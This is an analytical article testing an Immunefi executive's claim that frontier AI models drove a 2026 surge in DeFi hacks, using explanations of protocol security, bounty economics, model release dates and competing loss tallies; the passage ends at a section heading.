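# The Immunefi CEO's claim that AI models caused a "vulnerability apocalypse" in cryptocurrency

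## How DeFi holds money, how it is robbed, and what Immunefi does

Decentralized finance (DeFi) consists of lending, trading and similar services that run as programs on a blockchain instead of through a bank or broker. On October 30, 2026, these programs held about $84 billion, according to EconoTimes' *DeFi TVL Hits Lowest Since Aug. 21* (2026). Mitchell Amador runs Immunefi, a company that arranges rewards for people who report flaws in such programs. In June 2026 he said that new AI models were the main reason thieves were robbing DeFi more often, which he called a "vulnerability apocalypse". A model that reads code well would help with some kinds of theft far more than with others, so judging his claim requires knowing where the money is held and how thieves reach it.

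### A lending protocol from the inside

A blockchain is a record of who owns what, and thousands of computers each keep an identical copy. To move money, the owner of an account signs an instruction (a transaction) with a private key, which is in effect a very long password. The computers check the signature and update their copies. Most of DeFi runs on a blockchain called Ethereum.

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain with its own account. *Decentralized finance (DeFi)*, an introductory page from the Ethereum community, explains that a smart contract can hold funds and pay them out by fixed rules, and that it replaces the bank in DeFi. A protocol is a set of smart contracts that together provide one financial service.

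In a lending protocol, for example, depositors put stablecoins, tokens designed to stay at one dollar, into a pool and earn interest. Borrowers take stablecoins out of the pool, but they first have to lock up collateral worth more than the loan, such as $150 of ether, Ethereum's own currency, for a loan of $100. They don't have to disclose their identity or income. If the price of ether drops too far, the contract puts the collateral up for sale and uses the proceeds to repay the pool. Aave, the largest protocol of this type, held $16.36 billion and had $11.89 billion in active loans on November 10, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Aave's Lending Markets Hold $16.36 Billion in TVL* (2026).

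The rules depend on the price of ether, but a smart contract has no way to look it up. All the computers that keep the ledger must get the same result from the same inputs, and a price fetched from a website could change between one computer's request and the next. The usual solution, described in Collins's *Oracles*, is an oracle, a service that collects outside data and writes it to the blockchain, where every computer finds the same number. An oracle that supplies prices is called a price feed. Chainlink's *What Is a Blockchain Oracle?* explains that some feeds update on a schedule or whenever the price has moved by, for instance, 1 percent. If the feed had reported ether at twice its true price, the borrower with $150 of ether could have borrowed $200 and never repaid it, leaving the depositors $50 short.

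Some borrowers hold their assets on a different blockchain from the lending protocol. A bridge lets them use those assets on the protocol's chain, typically by locking the originals on their home chain and issuing a token that represents them. The protocol then accepts that token as collateral. If a thief gets a bridge to issue unbacked tokens, the protocol may be left with worthless collateral even though its own contracts worked correctly.

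Total value locked (TVL) is the usual measure of how much money a protocol holds. DefiLlama's *Data definitions* defines it as the value of all coins held in the protocol's smart contracts. The measure is imprecise. If a protocol holds only ether and ether falls by 20 percent, TVL falls by 20 percent even if nobody withdraws anything. DefiLlama also excludes active loans by default, because people can borrow, redeposit and borrow again. Saggese, Fröwis and colleagues (2025) noted in *Towards Verifiability of Total Value Locked (TVL) in Decentralized Finance* that published estimates for Ethereum alone ranged from about $80 billion to $190 billion at the end of 2024. When they recomputed TVL for 400 protocols from blockchain data, their results agreed with the published figures for 46.5 percent of them. Any claim that thieves took a given share of TVL is therefore imprecise too.

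### Why the code is an unusual target

A smart contract's code sits on a public ledger, whereas a thief who wants to study a bank's software must first obtain it. *Evaluating the Vulnerability Landscape of LLM-Generated Smart Contracts* (2026), a study of contracts written by AI, points out that anyone can copy a contract's code and test it offline for as long as they like. The contract also holds the money itself, so a flaw in a lending contract can let a thief take money at once. A flaw in ordinary software usually gives an intruder data or access, which the intruder must still turn into cash.

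Flawed contracts are slow to repair. Developers usually cannot change a contract after they deploy it, according to *Smart contract security*, another Ethereum community guide. Many teams get round this by keeping the balances in a permanent contract that passes every request to a second contract, which contains the rules and which the team can replace. Some also add an emergency stop. Both devices require somebody to hold special powers over the contract, and anyone who steals the keys to those powers can use them too. Teams therefore often spread control over several keys and require, say, three signatures out of five, though collecting these approvals delays the replacement.

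The lending protocol in the example also depends on code that its developers did not write: the price feed, the bridge, the contracts behind each token it accepts and the exchange where it sells collateral. *SoK* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 181 DeFi incidents between 2018 and 2022, found that academics and auditors had paid too little attention to unsafe dependencies of this sort, compared with attackers. The same openness lets anyone combine many protocols in one transaction, which either completes in full or is undone. This makes flash loans possible. A flash loan requires no collateral, but the borrower must repay it within the same transaction, so a thief with little money can briefly spend a very large sum.

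Transfers also go through in minutes, at any hour, and no bank can reverse them. Most stolen funds are never recovered, according to *Smart contract security*. In the attacks that Zhou and colleagues examined, defenders could have intervened only when the thief needed more than one transaction, which happened in 103 cases (56 percent).

### Code flaws and operational compromises

Some thieves exploit a code flaw, an error in a program's logic that lets them take money without stealing a password or key. Truebit Protocol lost $26.44 million this way in the first half of 2026 because an old pricing contract did not check whether a number was too large to store (Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović, *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset*, 2026).

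In an operational compromise, thieves get in through stolen keys, deceived staff, infected devices, suppliers or bad configuration. Step Finance lost about $40 million in 2026 after intruders got into executives' devices, according to *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026). In such cases the code may work as its developers intended. When thieves used stolen keys to take about 4,500 bitcoin from the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin in 2024, every transfer was technically valid, according to *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026).

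This distinction matters for Amador's claim because an AI model that is better at reading contracts makes code flaws easier to find but does not directly expose a key on somebody's laptop. AI could help attackers steal keys in other ways, such as by writing more convincing messages to staff, but that would be a separate claim and would need its own evidence.

Operational compromises are the rarer of the two but cost more per theft. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) sorts 218 incidents from January 2022 to March 2026 by main cause. Stolen private keys accounted for 24.4 percent of the money lost, phishing and other deception for 19.5 percent, and compromised suppliers for 3.1 percent. Together, these three causes accounted for 47 percent of the money lost and 64 incidents, or 29 percent of the total. Without the 2025 theft of $1.44 billion from the exchange Bybit, the operational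 share of losses drops to about 35 percent.

These shares are rough, and two honest counts of the same year can disagree. Some of Beyer's categories can include both code flaws and operational compromises. "Access control", with another 12.8 percent of losses, could cover both a missing permission check in the code and a compromised administrator's account. Thefts involving price feeds are also hard to classify. If a thief manipulates the price in a small market that a lending protocol relies on, the fault is in the protocol's design and counts as a code flaw. If the thief breaks into the company that runs the feed, it is an operational compromise. A single theft can also have several causes, and incident reports use inconsistent terms, according to *A Failure Mode Taxonomy and Severity Model for Ethereum Smart Contracts* (2026).

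### Audits, bug bounties and Immunefi's business

An audit is a paid review of code by a security firm, usually before launch. The auditors examine one version of the code within an agreed scope. As Beyer explains, they do not normally check how staff store their keys, the website customers use to reach the protocol, or outside suppliers. An audit can therefore miss most operational compromises.

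The label "audited" therefore gives less assurance than it seems to. Gattermayer and colleagues collected 135 incidents from the first half of 2026 and found a public audit from before the theft in 68 of them. The thief used a route the auditors had not examined in 46 of those cases and one they had examined in 20; the other two were unclear. The data include only protocols that were robbed, so they cannot show how much protection an audit gives. Two of the three researchers work for ack3, which sells audits. Auditors do miss flaws in code they have read. Balancer, a trading protocol, lost $128 million to a bug that eleven audits by four firms had missed, according to Immunefi's *Where 92% of Web3's Critical Bugs Are Reported*.

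A bug bounty begins after the audit. The protocol's team announces which contracts are in scope and what it will pay for flaws of each severity. The most serious flaws, called critical vulnerabilities, typically let an attacker take or freeze users' funds. An outside researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately and demonstrates that it is real. Somebody checks the report, and the team fixes the flaw and pays the researcher. Keeping the flaw secret until it is fixed is called responsible disclosure. Immunefi later publishes accounts of some fixed flaws, and its *Research* page lists dozens going back to 2021.

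The reward for reporting a flaw has to compete with what a hacker could steal by exploiting it. Immunefi proposed that protocols pay a share of the money at risk, ideally 10 percent or more, according to Consensys Diligence's *Why Your Web3 Project Needs A Bug Bounty Program* (2023). Under that rule, finding a flaw that endangered $200 million would earn $20 million. Actual payments have been smaller, and the largest that Immunefi lists is $10 million, for a critical bug in the bridge Wormhole.

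Amador founded Immunefi in 2020. Its main product is running bounty programs for protocols. The company told The Cryptonomist that it charges protocols a 10 percent fee on top of each reward, so the researcher receives the full amount. Protocols can instead buy an annual subscription without the fee. Immunefi also sells filtering of incoming reports, conventional audits, reviews of code changes, and audit competitions, in which many researchers search the same code for a fixed period.

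Immunefi says it serves more than 650 protocols and has paid researchers more than $140 million. It passed that sum in June 2026, when it had over 92,000 registered researchers and protected more than $180 billion in assets, according to The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* (2026). That asset total is more than twice what all DeFi protocols held in October, presumably because Immunefi's clients include whole blockchains. Immunefi also estimates that about 92 percent of the critical vulnerabilities that researchers disclose after launch come through its platform. It based the estimate on its own records and inferred its rivals' numbers from public information, but it could not count flaws that researchers reported directly to a protocol.

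Amador therefore sees more reports of serious flaws in live contracts than almost anyone, and his company earns more when the teams behind protocols worry about attack. On its home page, the company warns prospective customers that "Attackers are expected to use AI tools on code like yours." His view is also incomplete. The Block reported that $78 million of the first $100 million in rewards was for flaws in smart contracts. When Immunefi counts the flaws that thieves have exploited, it leaves out stolen keys and deception, reasoning that a bounty could not have prevented them.

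### AI models that read code

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Developers train it on vast amounts of text and program code, and it can analyse contracts that are new to it. An AI agent is such a model using tools to work through a task in many steps. It can run a program, use the result to choose what to try next, and continue for hours. Looking for a flaw in a contract is this kind of work and involves many wrong guesses.

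Attackers and defenders need nearly the same skill. A researcher who wants a bounty must find a flaw and prove that it can be exploited, which is most of what a thief has to do. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of AI and blockchains, observes that agents that can audit and patch contracts can also exploit them. Developers can scan their code before it holds any money. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) recommends this but warns that a scan alone gives false confidence. Developers also have to find every serious flaw, while a thief needs only one and can look for it in any contract that holds money, including old ones that nobody can repair.

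AI's effect on the cost of attacks may matter more than its brilliance. zkSecurity, a security firm, argues that AI can change the economics of attacks just by making each stage cheaper. A target that took a specialist weeks might take days, and a protocol once too small to bother with might become worth attacking. Defenders can make the same savings if their models are as good as the thieves'. According to Gizmodo, Anthropic at first restricted Mythos, one of its strongest models, to a small group of partners, and exchanges including Coinbase reportedly asked for access.

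## What Amador said, and what other security specialists said

Cointelegraph, a cryptocurrency news site, published its interview with Amador on June 11, 2026. He gave it at the WAIB Summit in Monaco, a conference on blockchains and AI scheduled for June 9 and 10, according to Monaco Life's *WAIB Summit Monaco set to return in June* (2026). Amador himself used the phrase "vulnerability apocalypse", but the statement that new frontier models were the main reason for the rise in hacks is the reporter's paraphrase, so it is unclear how strongly Amador put it. The word "main" matters because it is much harder to show that AI caused most of the rise than that some thieves use AI.

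### Five claims in one

The interview amounts to five claims:

1. Hacks of DeFi had resurged.
2. New AI models were the main cause.
3. AI currently helps attackers more than defenders.
4. Defenders will need three to four years to catch up.
5. Crowdsourced security could cut that to under two years.

Some of these claims could be true and others false. For example, hacks may have increased again for reasons unrelated to AI, and AI may help attackers more than defenders without having caused most of the thefts so far.

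A resurgence could mean more thefts or more money stolen, and the two can move in opposite directions. If thieves robbed twice as many protocols but took a quarter as much from each, the number of hacks would double and total losses would halve.

To test the claim that AI was the main cause of the increase, we would have to compare 2026 with what would have happened if nobody had released the new models. Suppose monthly thefts rose from 20 to 40. AI was the main cause if more than 10 of the extra 20 thefts would not have happened without it. Proof that thieves used AI in 15 of the 40 would not settle the question, because some of those thieves might have found the same flaw by hand a few weeks later.

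Whether AI favours attackers depends on how quickly each side adopts it as well as how good the models are. A model equally useful to both sides can still help thieves more for a while if they adopt it first, or if defenders take weeks to approve a fix they found with the model in an afternoon.

Three to four years from June 2026, defenders would catch up, which puts the date between mid-2029 and mid-2030. With crowdsourced security (bug bounties and audit competitions, both of which Immunefi sells), they would catch up before mid-2028. Testing this forecast also requires a definition of catching up, such as losses falling below some share of deposits, or researchers reporting most critical vulnerabilities before thieves find them.

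### Which models existed in April

April 2026 had more crypto hacks than any previous month, nearly one a day, according to Gizmodo's *Crypto Security Pioneer*. Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) reported that thieves took almost $600 million in two thefts, from Drift Protocol at about the start of the month and from Kelp DAO around April 19. Any model that contributed to these thefts must have been available beforehand.

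Cointelegraph's article names Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The dates come from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). The table adds three earlier models for comparison.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Named in the interview | Availability in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5 | No | Public all month |
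| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7 | No | Selected defenders and infrastructure companies only |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 16 | No | Public from mid-April |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23 | Yes | Paying users in the last week |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 28 | Yes | Not yet released |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9 | Yes | Not yet released |

None of the three models named in the interview had been publicly released when thieves robbed Drift and Kelp DAO. GPT-5.5 could have contributed to April's thefts only in the last week of the month. Nearly 200 OpenAI partners had tested it earlier, but nothing connects them to a theft. Opus 4.8 was released two weeks before the interview appeared.

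Fable 5 had been out for two days, and Anthropic had restricted what it would do. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, separate AI systems check each request and pass anything related to cybersecurity to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on June 12, the day after Cointelegraph published the interview, and restored it on July 1. Fable 5 cannot explain thefts that had already happened, though it may have been a reason to worry about the following months.

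These dates do not rule out AI as a cause, since thieves in April had access to other strong models. On CyberGym, a test in which models reproduce known flaws in ordinary software, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 79.0 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8 percent. A thief using the older model was so probably at little disadvantage, although OpenAI described the newer model's cybersecurity abilities as a step up. Anthropic said Opus 4.6 had no safeguards that blocked cybersecurity requests.

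Thieves may also have started work long before April. According to CryptoSlate's *Have AI agents made the entire $148 billion DeFi sector unsafe?*, the Drift theft followed six months of social engineering (deceiving people to gain access). That campaign would have begun around October 2025, when Anthropic's newest models were Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

The most charitable reading is that the three named models were examples of a generation released from late 2025 onwards. This reading avoids the problem with the dates, but it makes the claim harder to test, because laboratories now release models so often that almost any theft follows a recent launch.

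### Amador's other statements

Amador had sounded much more optimistic before June. In an interview with Decrypt, another news site, he predicted a "precipitous drop" in hacks within one to two years. The interview probably dates from autumn 2025, when he also spoke to LexBlog at the Token2049 conference in Singapore (*Securing DeFi*, 2025). If so, he expected the drop to come between autumn 2026 and autumn 2027.

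In a January 2026 interview published in CoinDesk's *Crypto’s worst year for hacks wasn’t a smart contract issue* (2026), Amador said that onchain security, meaning the security of the contracts themselves, was improving even though losses were still rising. The article attributes most of the 2025 losses to operational failures such as stolen passwords and deceived staff. ChainCatcher's *Immunefi CEO* (2026), which summarizes it, adds that Amador expected people to be the main target in 2026 because code was becoming harder to exploit.

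On June 4, a week before the Cointelegraph interview appeared, Amador commented on an Immunefi study of thefts from 2020 to 2025. The company said DeFi was "getting safer" because annual losses had fallen 74 percent from their 2022 peak. Amador called the remaining losses unacceptable but said that this was different from getting worse, and that "the industry is learning" (The Block, *Immunefi says DeFi is 'getting safer' as exploit losses fall 74%*, 2026).

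Amador also told The Block that AI was more powerful in defence than in attack. He said it lets more people attack because it reads code quickly and automates part of the search for flaws. But he said defence is mostly a problem of scale, and good tools make it easier to sort reports, watch transactions and simulate unusual cases.

Then came the "vulnerability apocalypse", and in October 2026 Amador said that the apocalypse was on schedule.

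Some of these statements are compatible. Immunefi's figures stop at the end of 2025, so they don't rule out a resurgence in 2026, and The Block noted that the number of incidents was already rising. AI could also help attackers first and still be more useful for defence in the long run. Amador told The Block that the gap closes for those who combine AI with disciplined staff, audits and bounties. If few teams had done so by June, attackers could be ahead for now.

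Amador's January and June statements are harder to reconcile. If people were going to be the main target in 2026, models that read code would be an unlikely main cause of the year's thefts. AI does help thieves deceive people, but "vulnerability apocalypse" suggests flaws in software. Amador may have changed his mind after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, which would be reasonable, but that does not explain the difference in tone between June 4 and June 11. A better explanation may be that he was presenting a study of past losses on one occasion and talking about new models on the other.

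His forecasts also changed. His comments to Decrypt pointed to a steep fall in hacks by autumn 2027 at the latest, while those in the June interview pointed to defenders catching up in mid-2029 at the earliest. The two forecasts overlap only if protocols adopt crowdsourced security and it works quickly. They concern slightly different things, since hacks could fall before defenders catch up, but a forecast that slips by about two years in eight or nine months should be treated as very uncertain.

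The October remark is hard to check because the dates in the June forecast are for the recovery, not the apocalypse. Amador made the remark about a year after the Decrypt interview, when the steep fall should have arrived by his more hopeful estimate.

### Aráoz's warning and the replies

Two weeks before Amador's interview, Manuel Aráoz, a co-founder of OpenZeppelin, which audits contracts and publishes code for other developers to reuse, had gone further. On May 27 he said on X that he now considered "*all* of DeFi unsafe", as PYMNTS's *Security Chief Warns of AI’s Outsized Threat to DeFi* reported. He had also privately advised friends and family to withdraw their money, even from large, established protocols such as Aave.

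Aráoz's reasons were that AI agents that write and test code had become "superhuman" at finding vulnerabilities, and that defenders have to fix every bug while a thief needs only one.

The second reason was true long before AI, so it cannot by itself explain a change in 2026. Better searching can also help the defender more than the slogan suggests. If a contract has ten serious flaws and its developers have an independent 90 percent chance of finding each one, they find all ten about 35 percent of the time. If the chance for each flaw rises to 99 percent, they find all ten about 90 percent of the time. A good enough model could therefore make perfect defence far more common, if the developers use it before the thieves do and can still change the contract. Neither condition holds for an abandoned contract that still has money in it.

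Fortune's *The AI arms race in cybersecurity has already started* (2026), a commentary from the exchange Coinbase, gives a better reason to think DeFi is a special case. It argues that AI generally favours defenders, because a company knows its own code, records and history better than an intruder does and can give all of this to a model. DeFi code is public, so a thief's model can read the same code as an auditor's. On this view, defenders have a much smaller advantage in DeFi than they usually do, which supports Amador's claim about who benefits from AI but doesn't show how many thefts AI has caused.

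Several people replied that Aráoz was focusing on the wrong problem. OpenZeppelin attributed most of the large losses in recent months to stolen keys, deceived staff, faked bridge messages and badly controlled permissions, and said that many incidents did not involve flaws in audited code, CryptoSlate reported. Stani Kulechov, the founder of Aave, made a similar point about weak internal controls. Marc Zeller, who founded the Aave Chan Initiative, called the warning "moronic" and said that code itself caused less than 10 percent of DeFi's problems over the past year, according to Gizmodo.

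Zeller's number looks too low. Only 29 percent of the incidents in Beyer's data had clearly operational causes. The periods differ and Beyer's categories are rough, but only a very generous count of operational causes would bring the code's share below 10 percent. OpenZeppelin's narrower statement, about large losses in recent months, is easier to defend.

Aráoz replied that he had always meant more than contract code, including badly chosen settings, a protocol's incentive design and how a team handles its keys. He thought AI agents were superhuman at finding those weaknesses too.

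A theft from the stablecoin issuer StablR the weekend before his post shows how far this reply applies. Any one of the company's three keys was enough to create new coins. According to Gizmodo, an attacker gained control of one key, removed the legitimate operators, created about $13.5 million in unbacked coins and left with ether worth nearly $3 million. An AI agent could plausibly have spotted that one key was enough, because such settings are often visible on the blockchain, but the attacker still had to get hold of a key.

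TRM Labs, a company that traces stolen cryptocurrency, told Bloomberg that the attackers behind the two largest thefts of April appeared to have used AI to select targets and design exploits. Most observers believe the attackers were linked to North Korea. If TRM Labs is right, AI can contribute even to thefts that sceptics class as operational. However, the firm was inferring the attackers' methods from how sophisticated the thefts were.

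Kulechov and Hayden Adams, the founder of the exchange protocol Uniswap, also said that defenders have the same tools. Adams expected AI to expose weak code and rushed launches sooner, but he expected well-built contracts to hold up. Banteg, a pseudonymous developer at the protocol Yearn Finance, accepted that attackers have an advantage but rejected the advice to leave DeFi, recommending older, well-tested protocols over new and exotic ones.

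A contract's age is a useful sign that it is safe but doesn't guarantee it. Gizmodo recalled that Balancer's flawed contract had run for years before thieves robbed it in 2025. An old contract has survived past attackers, but that is weaker evidence of safety if attackers have since become much better.

### Cheaper attacks without an apocalypse

In *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap*, the security firm zkSecurity agrees with Amador that AI has made thefts more common but rejects the language of apocalypse. It argues that AI makes attacks cheaper even when the model is unreliable, because a thief can afford to keep making weak attempts if each one costs little.

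Suppose a specialist needs $20,000 worth of time to search a small protocol and has a 2 percent chance of finding a flaw worth $500,000. The expected gain is $10,000, so the search loses $10,000 on average. If AI cuts the cost to $2,000, the same search makes an average profit of $8,000 with the same chance of success. A thief can then repeat the search on hundreds of small protocols.

zkSecurity sees this happening in a specialised corner of the field, zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. Few people could follow the code, and there was usually more money in simpler contracts. The firm calls this an "accidental shelter". In 2026 it counted the first two known exploits of such systems in live use. Friendly hackers carried out one of them to rescue about $1.5 million, and a thief took 5 ether in the other. Both systems had a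 setup mistake that audits often leave out of scope and that, according to the firm, an AI model can detect from a very simple request.

This example shows that AI could have found the mistakes, but not that the people who exploited them used AI. zkSecurity does not claim to know whether they did. A competent specialist who thought to check would presumably have noticed the mistakes too.

The firm dates the change to the end of 2025, when models and the software around them improved together. That date fits the April thefts better than the three models in Amador's interview do. The firm also believes that attackers adapt faster than most defenders, which is close to Amador's position. If the lower cost of attacks matters most, the number of thefts should rise fastest among small protocols, and the average theft should shrink. If instead models have become superhuman at finding flaws, as Aráoz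 believes, attackers should also start to exploit flaws in the code of large, well-audited protocols.

zkSecurity wrote after August, so it had seen several months of thefts that Amador and Aráoz had not. It cites monthly counts from another security firm, PeckShield, that show more thefts with less money taken in each. This is the pattern its theory predicts, but other causes could produce it too, such as a fall in the value of the assets that protocols hold.

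### Commercial interests and what experts can know

Almost everyone in this debate sells something that their own view makes more attractive.

| Speaker | Main point | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell Amador | AI is driving hacks, and crowdsourced security would speed recovery | Immunefi sells bounty programs and audit competitions |
| Manuel Aráoz | All of DeFi is unsafe | Co-founded OpenZeppelin but left in 2019 |
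| OpenZeppelin | Many incidents were operational | Sells audits of code |
| zkSecurity | AI makes attacks cheaper | Sells audits and an AI auditor called zkao |
| Stani Kulechov, Hayden Adams | AI also strengthens defence | Founded protocols that need users' money |
| Coinbase | AI favours defenders except where code is open | Runs an exchange that holds customers' assets itself |
| TRM Labs | The April attackers appear to have used AI | Sells tracing of stolen funds |

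Amador's claims may be true despite his commercial interest, but that interest is a reason to treat some of them with care. His estimate that crowdsourced security could roughly halve the wait is in effect an estimate of how well his own product works, and it should carry little weight without supporting data. His interest also gives him reason to be reassuring at times. Immunefi needs protocol teams to be frightened enough to pay for bounties, but it also needs DeFi to survive, and the message "getting safer" helps a company that claims some of the credit.

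Some critics accused Aráoz of fear marketing for OpenZeppelin. The charge is weak, because he had left the company seven years earlier and it publicly distanced itself from what he said. PYMNTS may have added to the confusion by describing him as the firm's head. OpenZeppelin's own position is convenient for it, because a company that audits code benefits when people blame thefts on something other than audited code.

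Statements against the speaker's own interest are more persuasive. zkSecurity sells an AI auditor, yet it admits that its AI tools missed bugs that it later found. Banteg works on a DeFi protocol and still concedes that attackers have an advantage. Anthropic's statement that models like Mythos can make cyberattacks "substantially easier and cheaper" is a less clear case, because it is awkward for the company but also advertises how capable its product is.

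These specialists differ in what they can observe as well as in their motives. Amador can see how the number of critical vulnerabilities that researchers report to Immunefi has changed. The auditors at zkSecurity can see how much faster they work with AI than they did two years ago. Both are good evidence of what AI can do for professionals who look for flaws in code. If AI suddenly helps honest researchers find many more flaws, it probably helps thieves too.

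However, neither group can see how thieves find flaws. A theft leaves a public record of transactions, but a contract robbed with the help of AI can look exactly like one robbed by a patient specialist. An expert who says AI was the main cause also has to estimate how many thefts would have happened without it, and running a bounty company gives no special insight into that.

The experts' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they did not form their opinions independently. Aráoz's and Amador's statements and the Coinbase commentary all appeared within about two weeks of one another, after the same thefts in April and the same announcement about Mythos, so all three could be wrong for the same reason.

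## Loss records: how much was stolen in 2026, and how often

Amador's first claim, that hacks of DeFi had resurged, can be checked because thefts from a blockchain leave a public trail. Several companies keep lists of these thefts, each with its own rules. They roughly agree on how much was stolen in the first half of 2026, but their counts of the thefts range from 87 to 344. The claim appears right about the number of thefts. Whether it is right about the amount stolen depends on how one treats a few very large thefts.

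### Falling losses up to 2025

Amador's company, Immunefi, publishes one of the longest series of loss figures. According to its *Ecosystem Vulnerability Scoreboard*, DeFi protocols lost $2.62 billion in 2022, $534 million in 2024 and $680.3 million in 2025. The median theft fell from $6 million in 2022 to $1.5 million in 2025. Immunefi took the data from DefiLlama and left out fraud and thefts from exchanges, so the totals exclude Bybit's loss in 2025.

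Most of the fall in DeFi losses between 2022 and 2025 was in thefts from bridges. In 2022, the worst year on record, thieves took $1.9 billion from nine bridges, which was 73 percent of the year's losses. In 2025, bridges accounted for 3 percent. Thieves took about $700 million from the rest of DeFi in 2022 and about $660 million in 2025, although Immunefi notes that DeFi also held more money by then.

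Immunefi has also compared losses with TVL. Thefts across all of crypto equaled 2.8 percent of TVL in 2025. Immunefi attributes about $790 million of that, or 0.66 percent of TVL, to flaws in code, after excluding the Bybit theft and a cluster of thefts from personal wallets. It calls 2025 the best year ever for the security of blockchain code. That may be true, but Immunefi published no 2024 figure with the same exclusions to compare with the 0.66 percent. The unadjusted rate for 2024 was 1.5 percent.

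Both series end in December 2025, though news stories have obscured this. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026) described DeFi losses in 2026 "so far" as 74 percent below their 2022 peak, but the 74 percent drop is from 2022 to 2025.

### 2026 month by month

DefiLlama recorded 34 thefts worth about $169 million in the first quarter, according to The Defiant (2026). Losses jumped to about $634 million in April, when the thefts of $285 million from Drift and $292 million from Kelp DAO made up 91 percent of the total. Losses then fell to $81.7 million in May and $75.9 million in June, according to PeckShield figures reported in The Block's *Crypto hack theft falls 7% in June to $76 million* (2026).

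Amador gave his interview after several weeks of modest losses, though thefts were still frequent. The Defiant reported 41 incidents in May, more than the "nearly one a day" that led April to be called the most-hacked month ever. The May count comes from a different report than the April figure, so the two may not be comparable.

Losses rose from $822.3 million in the second quarter to $1.28 billion in the third, and incidents rose from 223 to 255, according to the dashboard of CertiK (2026), a security firm that audits contracts. Little of this came in July, when Immunefi put losses at roughly $110 million, according to The Block's *Crypto lost $110 million to hacks in July* (2026). September was the worst month of the year up to then, with $742.5 million lost in 35 incidents, according to DefiLlama figures that Immunefi quotes. More than 40 percent of that came from a single theft of about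 $320 million from Liquid Network, a network for moving bitcoin.

On October 29, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. PeckShield's total for October was $6.48 billion across 56 major thefts, and EconoTimes' *Binance Incident Accounts for 97.4% of October Web3 Loss Estimate* (2026) gives $6.469 billion across 45. By either count, the month's other thefts totaled less than $200 million.

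PeckShield counted 64 major thefts worth $268.8 million in November, according to CoinLab's *PeckShield* (2026). About half of that money came from the French bank Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, and the attackers used cryptocurrency only to move it out. Another $49 million came from a Brazilian exchange. The other 62 thefts totaled about $87 million.

Amador spoke in June, so only losses from the first half of 2026 bear on his claim. QuillAudits, another auditor, found that DeFi protocols lost $935.3 million in those six months, compared with Immunefi's figure of $680.3 million for all of 2025. The two firms' lists differ, but Drift and Kelp DAO alone lost 85 percent as much as all of DeFi had lost the year before, so the pace of losses almost certainly rose. Without those two thefts, QuillAudits' total falls to $358 million, or about $717 million a year, which is close to the 2025 pace, so the resurgence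 Amador described came from those two thefts when measured in dollars.

Total cryptocurrency losses fell from $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025 to $972 million in the first half of 2026, according to *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026) by the tracing company TRM Labs. The 2025 Bybit hack accounts for the difference. CertiK's *Hack3D H1 2026 Report* (2026) calculates that losses rose about 28 percent excluding Bybit, and concludes that security had deteriorated in several respects.

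### Why the counters disagree

The table compares five counts of cryptocurrency thefts in the first half of 2026. The figures from Blockaid, a firm that monitors blockchain transactions, come from The Defiant's *Crypto Hacks Hit Record 212 Incidents in H1 2026* (2026). CertiK's come from The Defiant's *CertiK Says H1 2026 Web3 Losses Topped $1.31B* (2026). DefiLlama's second-quarter figures appear to stop in early June.

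| Counter | Thefts | Gross losses | Average theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuillAudits | 87 | $935 million | $10.8 million |
| DefiLlama | About 104 | $915 million | $8.8 million |
| TRM Labs | 207 | $972 million | $4.7 million |
| Blockaid | 212 | $1.1 billion | $5.2 million |
| CertiK | 344 | $1.31 billion | $3.8 million |

CertiK counted almost four times as many incidents as QuillAudits but only 40 percent more stolen money. Both firms would have recorded a theft as large as $292 million, so their counts differ over the small thefts, which are very common.

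Counting only thefts above a minimum size therefore greatly reduces the count but barely changes the total. Halborn's *Month in Review*, which lists only DeFi thefts of at least $1 million, has 11 for June 2026, with losses of just over $74 million. PeckShield counted 40 major incidents that month, with losses of $75.9 million. If PeckShield's list included all of Halborn's thefts at the same values, the other 29 would total about $2 million. The lists don't match that closely, partly because firms value the same theft differently. For example, PeckShield put the loss at Humanity Protocol at $31 million, while the project later put it at about $36 million.

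Loss totals also differ because CertiK counts phishing, in which a thief tricks somebody into approving a payment or giving up a password, and TRM Labs doesn't. In the first half of 2024, phishing made up 150 of the 408 incidents and 42 percent of the losses in CertiK's *2024 Q2H1 Hack3d Report* (2024). In the first half of 2026, four incidents caused about 85 percent of phishing losses.

Immunefi keeps a second list, which does include exchanges. They suffered only 20 of its 191 thefts in 2024 and 2025 but lost 55 percent of the money. The list's total losses therefore mostly reflect thefts from companies that hold customers' coins in their own wallets, rather than from DeFi.

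Most headlines use gross losses, which include funds that were later frozen or returned. CertiK put losses for the third quarter of 2026 at $1.28 billion gross and $879 million net. Much of that gap probably comes from Liquid Network, whose attackers returned $285 million after negotiations. For October, CertiK reported $6.5 billion gross and $3.47 billion net, because $3.03 billion had been frozen or returned, according to 品傳媒's *CertiK：2026年加密貨幣駭損達92億美元創紀錄 10月單月65億美元* (2026). Binance covered its customers' losses with its own money, but that did not reduce the amount the thieves kept.

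Organizations that track losses also revise their figures. TRM Labs first counted 75 incidents and $2.1 billion in losses for the first half of 2025, as Batycka reported at the time in *$2.1b in crypto lost to hacks and exploits*. It now counts 83 incidents and $2.3 billion. The most recent period in any list is therefore likely to be the least complete, so the 2026 counts will probably grow.

### From 97 thefts to 207

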